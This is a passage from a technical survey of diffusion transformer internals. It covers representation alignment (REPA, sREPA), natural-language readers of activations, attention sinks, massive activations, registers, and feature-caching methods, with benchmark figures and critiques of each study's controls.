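They also made REPA transfer more spatial structure by replacing the MLP with a convolution and subtracting the average patch from the target. With PE-Core-G, this lowered FID from 32.3 to 18.1 after 100,000 steps and from 10.4 to 7.8 after 400,000. With DINOv2, FID after 400,000 steps fell only from 7.8 to 7.5. Spatial structure clearly affects how quickly alignment helps, but it may make little difference to a fully trained model.

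Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point-Wise Matching*, target the relations between patches directly. Their method, sREPA, keeps REPA's loss and adds a second one. With $S_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of patches $i$ and $j$, one version is

$$L_{\text{structure}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(S_{ij}^{\text{encoder}}-S_{ij}^{\text{SiT}}\big)^2.$$

This loss would already be zero if REPA matched every patch perfectly, but Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *U-REPA*, measured an average similarity of only about 0.63 between SiT's converted tokens and the encoder's, which corresponds to an angle of 51°. Two tokens that should point in the same direction could each be 51° off and end up 102° apart, so REPA's loss only loosely constrains the relations between patches.

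After 400,000 steps, sREPA lowered FID from 24.4 to 20.5 in the smallest SiT and from 9.7 to 8.7 in the next size. In the largest, adding a loss on pairwise similarities lowered FID from 7.9 to 7.2. This supports the importance of relations between patches, but those relations can also carry meaning. An encoder that makes all the patches of a dog similar to each other and different from the grass has separated an object from its background. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that the class of the whole picture is what SiT lacks. The loss also acts on the converted tokens, so SiT's own tokens need not have the same structure.

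### Alignment in a U-Net

Tian and colleagues applied REPA to a U-Net-shaped version of SiT built from transformer blocks, and alignment worked best in the middle stage. Adding only a U-Net's skip connections to an ordinary SiT also moved the best block for alignment towards the middle, so the skip connections seem to explain at least part of the shift.

In SiT, alignment worked best around block 8, but probe accuracy peaked at layer 20. This is a counterexample to Tian and colleagues' view that the best block for alignment indicates where a network's most meaningful features are. Alignment may help most where the network still lacks good features.

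Matching patch by patch was harder in the U-Net, where similarity levelled off at about 0.60. Tian and colleagues therefore enlarged the middle grid to the encoder's size and added a loss on pairwise similarities, a year before sREPA. With guidance, the resulting model reached an FID of 1.41 in half the training time REPA needed to reach 1.42. The improvement may not be due to alignment, since adding shortcuts and a smaller middle grid to DiT had already lowered its FID after 400,000 steps from 20.1 to 13.8 without any alignment.

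### FLUX features for spatial reasoning

A different way to test features is to give them to another network, as Fan and colleagues did in DiFuse. The image branch of UniWorld-V1, which has the same blocks as FLUX.1, receives a photograph and the instruction to generate its depth map. DiFuse stops it near the end of denoising, takes the image tokens after block 18, and adds them to the matching visual tokens in the first eight layers of the language model. Fan and colleagues trained the connection on about 296,000 examples and compared it with the same training without FLUX features:

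| Features added to the language model | Average on four spatial benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 71.88 |
| Right picture, positions shuffled | 71.84 |
| Another picture's features | 72.60 |
| Random numbers | 72.80 |
| Right picture, right positions | 73.68 |

Shuffling the positions removed the whole gain, so the tokens evidently contain useful information about where things are in the image. But random numbers produced half the gain. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the added connection, and the features themselves account for the remaining 0.88 points.

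Blocks 18, 28 and 53 worked about equally well as sources, while block 17 scored about a point lower. All four are on Avrahami and colleagues' list of vital blocks, so this comparison cannot show whether vital blocks are better sources than others. It also does not show that FLUX.1 uses this information when it generates an image.

### Answers in plain language

A probe predicts one fixed property, such as the class of a picture. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, from November 2026, instead trains a language model to answer open questions about SD3.5-medium's activations. A small convolutional network compresses the 1,024 image tokens after block 8, 14 or 20 into 64 vectors. Llama-3.1-8B receives these vectors in place of 64 words, followed by a question. The team trained the system on 2.5 million questions about 500,000 generated images, with a separate version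 for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

Some questions concern details in the prompt, and others concern details that the model chose itself. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, a question of the second kind asks for the letter's colour. At step 6, with Gemini as the judge, the accuracies were:

| What the answering model received | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
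|---|---|---|
| The reader, without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| The reader, with another image's activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| A vision-language model, with the predicted image at that step | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The reader, with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The controls rule out guessing from the question alone. The reader also did better on details the prompt didn't mention than a vision-language model that saw both the prompt and the blurry predicted image.

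That comparison favours the reader, though, because only the reader was trained on SD3.5-medium's images. It could infer the prompt from the activations and then predict what this model usually draws, before the model has generated the detail. Training a second reader on the prompts alone would show how much this contributes.

Readers answered questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint almost as accurately at step 6 as at step 21. Accuracy improved much more for textures, clothing and colours. Counts became readable mainly between steps 13 and 21, whereas materials and colours improved mostly before step 13. This fits the idea that layout forms first, but a wrong answer can mean the reader missed information that was there. Readers also did worse at steps far from the one they had trained on, so the format of the activations probably changes as the noise disappears.

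### From readable to used

The same team then tested whether the information affects the picture. They trained a LoRA correction to SD3.5-medium until the reader's output at step 6 was, for example, "pencil sketch". If the reader had relied on irrelevant patterns, this could have changed its output without changing the picture. But the pictures also changed, and with only small changes to the image allowed, they gained the requested attribute in 41 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for an earlier method, Concept Sliders. With larger changes allowed, the rates were 81 and 76 percent.

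A second experiment looked for the parts of the network responsible. The team generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They used the reader's gradients to rank 1,375 components, mostly attention heads and MLPs, and copied the outputs of the highest-ranked ones from one run into the other at every step:

| Components copied | Random choice | Ranked with a vision-language model | Ranked with the reader |
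|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

The percentages measure how often the attribute changed to match the other picture. Some of these components affect almost everything, especially the MLP in block 0. To test whether components also have more specific roles, the team trained corrections for only eight at a time. The requested attribute appeared in 34 percent of images when the eight components were ranked for that attribute, 17 percent when they were ranked for a different one, and 8 percent when they were chosen at random.

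These interventions show that the reader can find components that control an attribute. But the copied outputs also affect everything computed from them, so the interventions do not show that later blocks use the particular information the reader reads after block 20. A more direct test would remove only that information at block 20 and check whether the attribute disappears from the picture.

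## Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention maps and activations in a diffusion transformer both contain extreme values with no obvious link to the picture. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content explains. A massive activation is a value in one or two fixed channels that is far larger than the values in the other channels. In language models, both tend to occur in the same few tokens, such as the first one. In diffusion transformers, they are easier to tell apart because only a few tokens are sinks, while every image token has massive activations.

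### Why softmax produces sinks

Because attention weights sum to 1, a head must attend to something even when its output isn't useful. Training can solve this by producing a token whose key matches almost any query and whose value vector is close to zero. If most of the weight goes to that token, the head adds almost nothing. Li and colleagues, who compared sinks in diffusion and autoregressive image generators, give essentially this explanation. AdaLN gates can't replace such a token, since they scale all image tokens identically and act after the heads' outputs have been mixed.

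One token among SD3's 4,429 needs a much higher score than the others to draw a large share of the attention. If the others all have equal scores, it gets half of the attention when its score is higher by $\ln 4428\approx 8.4$, and 90 percent when it is higher by 10.6.

Researchers can disable a sink by blocking it before the softmax or by setting its value vector to zero. Let $a$ be the weight a query gives to the sink, $v$ the sink's value and $o$ the attention output. The new outputs are

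$$o_{\text{blocked}}=\frac{o-a\,v}{1-a},\qquad o_{\text{zeroed}}=o-a\,v.$$

If the sink's attention weight is $a=0.9$ and its value vector $v$ is almost zero, zeroing $v$ changes almost nothing, but blocking the sink makes the output vector about ten times as long, because the other tokens' weights now sum to 1 instead of 0.1. Blocking a sink can therefore change the image a lot even if the sink contained no information.

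### Blocking the sinks in SD3

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether generation depends on sinks. They identified them afresh for every head and timestep by averaging the attention that each token $j$ receives from all $N$ queries:

$$m_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ij}$$

Wu and Summa found that the top token in the layer they number 12 received 9.5 percent of all attention, averaged over heads, where an equal share would be 0.02 percent. The top token received 1.9 percent in layer 6 and 5.1 percent in layer 18. Of 48,000 sinks they recorded, 47,999 were text tokens. They note that the measure somewhat favours text because most queries come from image tokens.

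They then blocked the sinks while generating images for 553 GenEval prompts, with the same seeds as in the normal run:

| Sinks blocked in each head | Change in CLIP score | Change in predicted preference (HPS-v2) | Perceptual distance from the original (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top one, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Top five, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

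The CLIP score is normally about 0.33, and Wu and Summa treated changes below 0.002 as negligible. Alignment, as measured by a question-answering model, also did not drop when they blocked one sink per head. In SDXL, the CLIP score did not change when they blocked sinks in the middle of the U-Net, in either self-attention or cross-attention.

Blocking sinks did change the pictures themselves. In a test with 64 prompts, blocking the top sink in all heads of layer 12 gave an LPIPS distance of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a random token. Wu and Summa conclude that sinks carry information that shapes the picture but isn't needed for alignment. However, their control blocks the same number of tokens without removing the same amount of attention. A random token typically receives a tiny share of the attention, so blocking it redistributes very little. A fairer control would block enough ordinary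 tokens to remove as much attention as the sink receives.

They also describe the shift as comparable to an aggressive change of sampling settings, which understates it. The FID between normal and altered images was 432 to 996, compared with 115 for a new seed and 331 for a different scheduler.

The null result on alignment is strongest when only one sink per head is blocked. Blocking 10 sinks lowered predicted preference by 0.005 more than blocking random tokens did, and blocking 50 lowered it by 0.020 more. The CLIP score did not fall significantly, but with 50 sinks blocked its confidence interval ran from −0.008 to +0.004, too wide to rule out a loss well above the study's own threshold.

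The evidence from changing value vectors is weaker. Wu and Summa report that replacing them with zeros or averages had no effect, but they used only 32 prompts. The suppression they report for these tests is at the first position in the sequence, which is almost never one of the sinks they identified.

Token order complicates Wu and Summa's comparison of SD3 with language models, where the first token is often the sink. They found no sink at position 0 in SD3, but the image tokens come first in their sequence, so position 0 is a corner of the picture. The sinks they did find are near the start of the text and could include its first token. They left identifying these tokens to future work.

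### Sinks in other generators

In October 2026, Li and colleagues showed that the preference for text tokens is not universal. They compared FLUX.1 [dev], Z-Image (another diffusion transformer) and Infinity-2B, an autoregressive model that builds a picture at 13 increasingly fine scales. In FLUX.1, image tokens made up 41 percent of the strongest sinks early in generation and 50 percent late. In Z-Image, their share rose from 7 to 13 percent.

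The most common sink in FLUX.1 was the eighth text position, which ranked first in 13 percent of heads. The last text position ranked first in 6 percent and the bottom-left corner of the image in 3 percent. Sinks were much more consistent across heads in Infinity-2B, where the first token ranked first in 38 percent of heads and among the top five in every head.

Removing the main sink tokens had very different effects:

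| Model | Tokens removed | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Three common sinks, at every step | 67.1 | 64.8 |
| Infinity-2B | First token, from the first scale on | 64.6 | 11.4 |
| Infinity-2B | First token, from the fourth scale on | 64.6 | 62.9 |

Infinity-2B's collapse does not prove that it needs a sink, because its first token is also the only token at the coarsest scale. Removing that token deletes the coarse image on which all the finer scales build. FLUX.1 updates the whole image at every step and has no comparable token.

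FLUX.1's 2.3-point loss on GenEval is small but relevant to Wu and Summa's result. GenEval officially scores images with an object detector, while Wu and Summa used its prompts but scored the images mainly with CLIP, which might miss small errors in counts or positions. On DPG-Bench, which uses longer and denser prompts, FLUX.1's score rose slightly, from 83.7 to 84.2, so the evidence for a real loss is mixed.

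Li and colleagues also intervened on the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention. Averaged over four metrics, FLUX.1's scores fell by 0.2 percent when they penalised attention to the sinks, 0.7 percent when they zeroed the sinks' values and 4.2 percent when they removed the heads entirely. Zeroing the values should have been harmless if they were all near zero already, so some sinks probably contribute content. The large loss from removing heads is weaker evidence about sinks, because in Z-Image removing 50 random heads lowered GenEval from 76.2 to 74.0, while removing the 50 most concentrated heads lowered it to 72.9.

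### Meaningful but not necessary

In Qwen-Image, the template tokens are strong sinks, and the evidence suggests they pick up an object's identity from the image tokens. This doesn't contradict Wu and Summa, who blocked sinks in at most three of SD3's 24 layers, whereas the Qwen-Image experiments intervened on the template tokens across many blocks. A text token blocked in layer 12 can still pass on information in layer 13, and other tokens may hold the same information. SD3 also has no template tokens.

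Wu and Summa's result therefore shows that SD3 can still follow the prompt, as measured by CLIP, without its strongest sinks in a few layers, which is a narrower claim than that sinks are unnecessary for alignment. A direct comparison would block all attention to sinks in every layer of both models and then check which requested objects still appear.

### Registers in pixel-space models

A related problem occurs in image encoders such as DINOv2, where a few background patches develop unusually long vectors that spoil the attention maps. Developers can prevent this by adding registers, which are learnable tokens that belong to no part of the picture. The long vectors then form in the registers instead of the patches. A long vector is not the same thing as an attention sink, although one token can be both.

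Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, looked for such patches in diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet. They found none, yet adding registers still improved models that generate pixels directly. With the same base-size transformer in three settings, the FID scores were:

| What the model generates | FID without registers | FID with registers |
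|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 | 5.30 |
| Latents of an ordinary autoencoder | 7.20 | 7.17 |
| DINOv2 features | 9.40 | 10.12 |

Pixel-space models had the longest and noisiest internal vectors. Registers shortened the image tokens' vectors. They also smoothed the feature maps, mainly at high noise levels. This may explain why registers help most there, although Starodubcev and colleagues say they lack a full explanation.

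The registers took on different roles. After the fifth of 12 blocks, a linear probe could identify the picture's class with about 90 percent accuracy from some registers, which store information about the whole picture. Accuracy was only about 2 percent for the registers with the longest vectors, which seem to hold little information beyond their magnitude.

The effect of registers also depended on where they were added. Adding them from block 4 onwards lowered FID after 120 epochs from 11.1 to 6.45, but adding them from the first block raised it to 11.9. Registers probably do more than absorb unwanted attention, since otherwise they should also help in the early blocks. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that the early blocks have not yet formed any meaningful content for the registers to store.

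Some models already have tokens that work like registers. JiT, a pixel-space transformer, repeats the class label as a series of extra tokens. In the base-size test, these tokens lowered FID from 7.39 to 4.71. Blank registers lowered it to 5.30, so most of the gain came from simply having extra tokens.

Text tokens may play the same role in an MM-DiT. The training loss covers only the image, so it discourages very long vectors in image tokens but not in text tokens. Starodubcev and colleagues found unusually long vectors among the text tokens of SD3.5-Large, Qwen-Image and Z-Image. FLUX.1 also had several long image tokens, but these disappeared in later layers. The training loss plausibly explains why extreme tokens are mostly text, but not why image tokens make up half of FLUX.1's strongest sinks late in generation.

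Li and colleagues added one trained register token to FLUX.1 and left the other weights unchanged. GenEval rose from 67.1 to 68.9, but the register was the strongest sink in only 0.5 percent of heads, and the existing sinks barely weakened. The gain is therefore very unlikely to have come from replacing the old sinks. Training the register may instead have adapted FLUX.1 slightly, as a small amount of fine-tuning would.

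### Gates as an alternative to sinks

A gate on each head's output would let the head add nothing without needing a sink. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TSGate* on 12-layer models trained from scratch on captions arranged under headings such as "#Summary". The models used the heading markers as sinks, giving "#" and line breaks more than 20 times the attention of an average token. The baseline model followed ordinary prompts, which contain no such headings, much less well.

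Zhang and colleagues compared two gates. With $A$ for the combined attention outputs of all heads and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1, TSGate computes

$$Y=\big(A\odot\sigma(C+B(t))\big)\,W_o.$$

$C$ depends on the token, and $B(t)$ depends only on the timestep. A plain gate omits $B(t)$.

| Model | Ordinary prompts (DPG-Bench) | Prompts with headings (DPG-Bench) | GenEval |
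|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 55.5 | 78.6 | 0.786 |
| Plain gate | 59.0 | 78.3 | 0.786 |
| TSGate | 60.7 | 79.4 | 0.806 |

The plain gate reduced the sinks most, but TSGate scored higher, so removing sinks cannot fully explain the scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to image tokens attending more to text in the first steps. At the noisiest step, in layer 5, the text's share of attention was 15.9 percentage points higher with TSGate than with the plain gate, and 7.8 points higher than with no gate. But the plain gate beat the ungated model on ordinary prompts despite having the least early attention to text, so early attention cannot fully explain the scores either.

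Losing the heading sinks also explains little of the original problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed the headings but kept the descriptions, the ungated model's score fell only from 78.6 to 77.2. Most of the 23-point drop appeared when they shortened the descriptions or replaced them with the benchmark's original prompts. The timestep term does seem to matter, since reversing its learned schedule in the finished model lowered the score on ordinary prompts by 2.6 points.

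### A few channels in every image token

Massive activations follow a more regular pattern than sinks. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines them as values about 100 times the median magnitude. In FLUX.1 they occurred in channels 154 and 1446 of the 3,072, and in SD3.5 they occurred in channel 676. They appeared in every image token, whatever the picture showed.

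The channels with massive activations also have unusually large AdaLN gates. A large gate lets each block add more to that channel of the residual stream, so the values could build up from block to block. The evidence for this is that the peaks coincide. A causal test would lower the gate in one such channel and check whether the massive value disappears.

These values interfered with matching when Gan and colleagues used diffusion transformers to find corresponding points in two photographs, such as the left ear of two different cats. The usual method compares token vectors by cosine similarity. A large value shared by both vectors inflates that similarity, just as a shared timestep term can inflate the similarity between conditioning vectors. If two tokens share a value of 40 in one channel, and the rest of each vector has length 10 and points in an unrelated direction, their similarity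 is 0.94.

Their method, DiTF, passes the tokens through the model's own AdaLN step, which shrinks the massive channels, and then sets the remaining large channels to zero. On SPair-71k, a benchmark of such matches, a point counts as correct if it falls within a set distance of the true one:

| Features | Correct points |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1, unchanged | 29.9% |
| FLUX.1, after AdaLN | 65.3% |
| FLUX.1, after AdaLN and with channels removed | 67.1% |
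| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | 57.7% |
| DINOv2 | 55.6% |

FLUX.1 therefore already had good features for matching, but in a form that cosine similarity could not use. AdaLN rescales every channel, however, so the 35-point gain isn't due only to the massive ones. Removing just channels 154 and 1446 from the unchanged features would separate their effect from that of rescaling the rest. When Gan and colleagues trained a segmentation network on FLUX.1's features instead, AdaLN raised mIoU from 43.8 to 53.6. This gain was smaller, probably because a network can learn to give the massive channels less weight, while cosine similarity has no weights to adjust.

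### Little local information, or the key to local detail?

Gan and colleagues concluded that massive activations hold little local information because they vary little across the picture relative to their size. Their measurements support this better for SD3.5 than for FLUX.1:

| Channel, ranked by size | SD3.5, mean and spread across patches | FLUX.1, mean and spread across patches |
|---|---|---|
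| 1st | −44.5 ± 0.5 | 40.7 ± 4.0 |
| 2nd | 2.0 ± 1.4 | −31.6 ± 8.5 |
| 10th | −0.2 ± 2.4 | −0.4 ± 3.2 |
| 20th | −0.3 ± 2.1 | 0.5 ± 2.9 |

In absolute terms, FLUX.1's two massive channels vary more from patch to patch than the ordinary channels in the table. Their large means do not prevent a later layer from using this variation, because the layer can subtract a constant.

Five months later, an overlapping team reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set the massive channels to zero after a single block and let generation continue. In SD3, where the massive channel is number 810, the objects, colours and layout mostly survived, but textures, eyes and hair deteriorated. On CLIP and BLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, the altered images won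 51 percent and 46 percent of comparisons with the originals. They won only 3 percent on predicted human preference and 8 percent on an aesthetic score. Zeroing the same number of random channels barely changed the example images.

That control is weak because the changes differ so much in size. SD3's massive value is about 150, while a random channel may already be near zero. Zeroing it also affects the other channels, since the next block divides each token by its standard deviation. If SD3's other 1,535 channels had a standard deviation of 1, the full vector would have one of

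$$\sqrt{1+\frac{150^2}{1536}}\approx 4.0.$$

Zeroing channel 810 would then make every other normalised value about four times as large. This change of scale could cause the loss of detail, even if the channel itself contained no detail.

Gan and colleagues also used the damaged model for guidance. Their method, Detail Guidance, moves the normal prediction away from the damaged model's, as *Seg4Diff* did with its blurred run. Combined with classifier-free guidance in SD3, this raised predicted preference from 28.2 to 29.9, while the CLIP score fell slightly, from 26.6 to 26.3. That fits the view that the two predictions differ mostly in detail. Without classifier-free guidance, however, the method also improved alignment, raising the BLIP score from 66.7 to 76.5 in SD3 and from 57.6 to 80.6 in FLUX.1. The massive channels, or the damage from zeroing them, must therefore affect more than fine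 texture.

### Timestep, meaning or scale

The size of massive activations depends mainly on the timestep. In SD3, it stayed close to 150 across 1,000 prompts but rose steadily as the noise disappeared. Gan and colleagues infer that the timestep controls how much detail the network adds by way of these channels. SD3's conditioning vector barely changes with the prompt, so the gates computed from it should not change much either.

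The DiTF experiments also support this. Matching with FLUX.1 reached 60.9 percent when AdaLN received only the timestep, but 20.3 percent when it received only the prompt summary. The latter result is worse than with unchanged features, but it is weak evidence because AdaLN never received a prompt without a timestep during training.

Even if their size is nearly constant, the massive channels could contain information about the prompt that a plot of their average size would not show. A 1% variation in a value of 150 is 1.5, which could be a substantial signal in an ordinary channel.

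The findings on local information and local detail can both be true. A channel with the same value in every token cannot specify where a hair or an eyelash goes, but later blocks may still need that value to tell how much noise remains or to keep their inputs at the right scale. Four interventions would help to separate the possibilities:

| Change to the massive channels | Informative result |
|---|---|
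| Give every image token the average value for that picture | If detail disappears, the differences between tokens matter |
| Set them to zero, but keep the normal run's normalisation factors | If detail survives, the earlier damage came from the change of scale |
| Copy them from another prompt at the same timestep | If an object or style moves with them, they carry meaning |
| Copy them from another timestep with the same prompt | If the amount of detail changes, they act as a timestep signal |

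The last test also needs the normalisation factors held fixed, because values from another timestep differ in size and so change the normalisation. This would show whether later blocks respond to the channel itself.

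## Feature caching: what is recomputed without need

Copying activations between timesteps would help explain massive activations, and it is also a popular way to speed up diffusion transformers. A 50-step run applies the same network 50 times to a latent that changes only a little between steps. Feature caching stores the outputs of layers, blocks or the whole network and reuses them at later steps. Developers mostly want the speed, but each reuse is also a small experiment, because if the image comes out the same, recomputing the output would have added little.

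### One full step in five

The simplest rule runs the whole network at one step and reuses its features for the next $N-1$ steps. Counting steps in the order the sampler takes them, with $F_s$ for a feature at a full step $s$,

$$\hat F_{s+k}=F_s\quad(k=1,\dots,N-1),\qquad \text{saving}=\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With 50 steps and $N=5$, the network runs in full at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 46. These 10 full steps are a fifth of the total, so generation could be up to five times as fast. Real gains are smaller. FORA, an early caching method for diffusion transformers, reuses the outputs of attention and MLP layers. In *Beyond Fixed Formulas*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran FORA on FLUX.1 [dev] with $N=5$. It reduced computation by a factor of 4.16, to the equivalent of 12 full steps, and made generation 3.69 times as fast.

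The conclusions we can draw from caching depend on what the method reuses. If it uses the same final network output, the velocity, for $N$ steps, the sampler moves $N$ times in the same direction, which is the same as taking one large step. If the image is still good, the sampler was taking more steps than it needed, but this is not evidence that any part of the network was unnecessary.

Reusing the outputs of individual blocks is a more specific test, provided that the residual stream stays current. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CorGi*, compared two ways of caching a block, where $u$ is the sum of its attention and MLP updates:

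$$\text{whole output: }\;\hat x_s^{\ell+1}=x_{\text{old}}^{\ell+1}\qquad\qquad\text{updates only: }\;\hat x_s^{\ell+1}=x_s^{\ell}+u_{\text{old}}^{\ell}$$

Reusing a block's whole cached output discards everything that earlier blocks have computed at the current step. When Son and colleagues did this in alternate blocks, the images collapsed, but caching only the blocks' updates preserved the images.

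### Forecasting instead of copying

Features drift between full steps, so newer methods try to predict them. TaylorSeer, introduced in *From Reusing to Forecasting* (2025), extrapolates from the last few full steps with a Taylor series:

$$\hat F_{s+k}=F_s+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta^iF_s}{i!}\left(\frac kN\right)^{i}$$

Here $\Delta F_s=F_s-F_{s-N}$ is the change since the previous full step, $\Delta^2F_s$ is the change in that change, and so on. Suppose a feature has the values 7, 10 and 12 at full steps 1, 6 and 11. For step 13, plain reuse gives 12. A first-order forecast extends the latest trend to $12+0.4\times2=12.8$. The second-order term accounts for the slowing growth and lowers the forecast to 12.72.

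Such forecasts work only if features change smoothly between full steps. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Only 16 Tokens in One Timestep*, provide a good test on DiT-XL/2, the largest of Peebles and Xie's models:

| Method on DiT-XL/2 | Computation (TFLOPs) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No caching, 10 steps | 4.75 | 12.15 |
| FORA, $N=6$ (plain reuse) | 4.76 | 9.15 |
| TaylorSeer, $N=6$ (first-order forecast) | 4.76 | 3.62 |
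| ClusCa, $N=6$ (forecast plus 16 recomputed tokens) | 5.52 | 3.16 |

FORA and TaylorSeer use the same amount of computation here, so the drop from 9.15 to 3.62 comes from forecasting. Forecasting matters less over short gaps. On FLUX.1 [dev], Shen and colleagues found that it lowered the LPIPS distance to the uncached picture from 0.25 to 0.23 at $N=3$ and from 0.49 to 0.35 at $N=5$.

Shen and colleagues also note that every such forecast is a fixed weighted sum of past features. In the example, the second-order forecast is $1.48\times12-0.56\times10+0.08\times7$. They instead learned these weights for the final layer, separately for each timestep, from only 50 generated images. At $N=5$, this lowered the LPIPS distance to 0.21. Weights learned from prompts of random characters worked almost as well as those from ordinary prompts. How these features change over time therefore seems to depend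 mostly on the model and the timestep, and little on the picture's content. The straight paths of rectified flow probably contribute to this regularity.

An LPIPS distance of 0.35 means the picture is noticeably different, but not necessarily worse. With the same TaylorSeer settings, Zheng and colleagues measured an ImageReward of 0.986, compared with 0.990 without caching. *From Reusing to Forecasting*, the TaylorSeer paper, describes its 4.99-fold acceleration of FLUX as almost lossless, which is easier to defend as a claim about image quality than about reproducing the same image.

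### Early steps and late steps

In *Precise Cache*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested individual timesteps in 50-step video generation. They replaced the network's output at one step with the output from the step before, then let generation continue normally. This changed the finished video considerably at an early, noisy step, but changed almost nothing at a late step.

The similarity of neighbouring outputs did not predict this. Outputs also differed quite strongly in the late steps, but mostly in their high frequencies, which contain fine detail. Reusing only the high frequencies had a negligible effect, while reusing the low frequencies caused most of the change. A large difference between two features therefore doesn't prove that the new one needs to be computed. The metric, mean squared pixel difference, is somewhat biased towards this result, because moving an object changes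 far more pixels than blurring a texture. An early error also has more steps in which to spread.

Their method, PreciseCache, runs the network on a shrunken latent to estimate the change in low frequencies, and performs a full step once the accumulated change is large enough. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CacheScope* that the change in a feature reflects both how far the latent has moved and how strongly the network responds. CacheScope runs the first block at every step and divides the relative change in its output by the relative change in its input. If both change by 10 percent in one step, the ratio is 1. If the input changes by 2 percent and the output by 6 percent in another, the ratio is 3, so the second step adds more to the running total that triggers a full computation, although its output changed less.

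With the same number of full steps, this placement lowered the median LPIPS distance on FLUX.1 [dev] to 0.082, from 0.135 for the best method that uses the raw change, at a speed-up of about 2.95×. More complex forecasts were not consistently better than a stable first-order one. Wang and colleagues similarly found almost no difference between plain reuse and TaylorSeer on the video model Wan2.1-14B, at a little over twice the normal speed. Over gaps this short, the choice of which steps to run in full seems to matter more than the method used to fill in the steps between them.

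### Stable blocks and small updates

Caching a block can cause much less error than removing it. Suppose one block adds 10.0 to a channel at one step and 10.1 at the next, while another adds 0.1 and then 0.3. Removing the first block at the second step causes an error of 10.1, but reusing its old update causes an error of only 0.1. For the second block, the errors are 0.3 and 0.2. The first block therefore matters far more to the picture, but caching it causes less error.

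Son and colleagues measured both kinds of effect. They first removed single blocks of SD3.5 at every step and compared the outputs. Only a few blocks had a strong effect at any given step, and these changed over time. In one picture, block 1 mostly affected a dog and block 9 a sandwich, but a single picture is weak evidence that blocks specialise in regions.

To decide what to cache, however, CorGi uses

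$$\text{contribution}_\ell=1-\text{CKA}(\text{block }\ell\text{ now},\ \text{block }\ell\text{ one interval ago}),$$

where CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical features. This measures how much a block's output has changed, not how much the picture depends on it, so "contribution" is a misleading name. A block that adds the same essential vector at every step would score zero.

CorGi runs every block for the first 20 percent of the steps and then at the start of each interval. With intervals of five steps on FLUX.1 [dev], it recomputed at most 8 of the 57 blocks at the steps in between, and the images stayed close to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.09. The other blocks' cached updates still entered the residual stream, so those blocks were not dispensable. Son and colleagues also tried choosing which blocks to recompute at every step, without regularly refreshing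 all of them. Some blocks then stayed cached for a long time, and the images got worse.

PreciseCache chooses which blocks' old updates to reuse by the size of those updates. In Wan2.1-14B, a few "pivotal" blocks changed their input substantially, while most changed it little. Reusing the old updates of the non-pivotal blocks increased the speed-up from 2.15 to 2.63 times and lowered the score on VBench, a benchmark for generated video, only from 83.52 to 83.43. A small update can still matter if a later block is sensitive to it, and PreciseCache does not test the effect of removing these updates.

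### Do some tokens need more computation?

In *Accelerating Diffusion Transformers with Token-wise Feature Caching*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that some image tokens changed about 2.5 times as much as the average token between neighbouring steps. When they added equally strong noise to one token at a time in the first layer, the resulting error in the final layer was more than ten times as large for some tokens as for others. Their method, ToCa, therefore recomputes selected tokens and reuses cached features for the rest. It scores tokens by their influence on other image tokens, their attention to the text, how often it has already cached them, and how evenly the selection covers the picture. ToCa ran 1.93 times as fast on PixArt-α and 2.36 times as fast on OpenSora, a video model, with almost no loss of quality.

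An overlapping team soon questioned the selection. In Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Token-wise Feature Caching*, the researchers recomputed 10 percent of FLUX.1 [dev]'s tokens at each cached step and compared ways of choosing them:

| Tokens recomputed | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| Highest attention scores | 0.9798 |
| Random | 0.9806 |
| Least similar to one another | 0.9811 |
| Most similar to one another | 0.9715 |
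| All tokens at every step (no caching) | 0.9898 |

The first three rows are too close to rank, but random selection does at least as well as selection by attention. It also works with fast attention routines that never store the attention weights. The results suggest that ToCa's attention scores are a poor guide to which tokens need recomputing, and that a varied selection may be more useful. They are still consistent with the tenfold difference in sensitivity.

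ClusCa, the method of Zheng and colleagues, ensures variety by grouping similar tokens. At each full step, it divides the image tokens into, for example, 16 clusters. At the following steps, it recomputes one random token per cluster and moves the other tokens' cached features part of the way towards the new result:

$$C_i\leftarrow\gamma\,\mu_i+(1-\gamma)\,C_i$$

$C_i$ is the cached feature of token $i$, $\mu_i$ is the new feature from its cluster, and $\gamma$ sets how far the update spreads. For a 1024 by 1024 image in FLUX.1, 16 tokens are 0.4 percent of the total. The clusters changed little between neighbouring steps.

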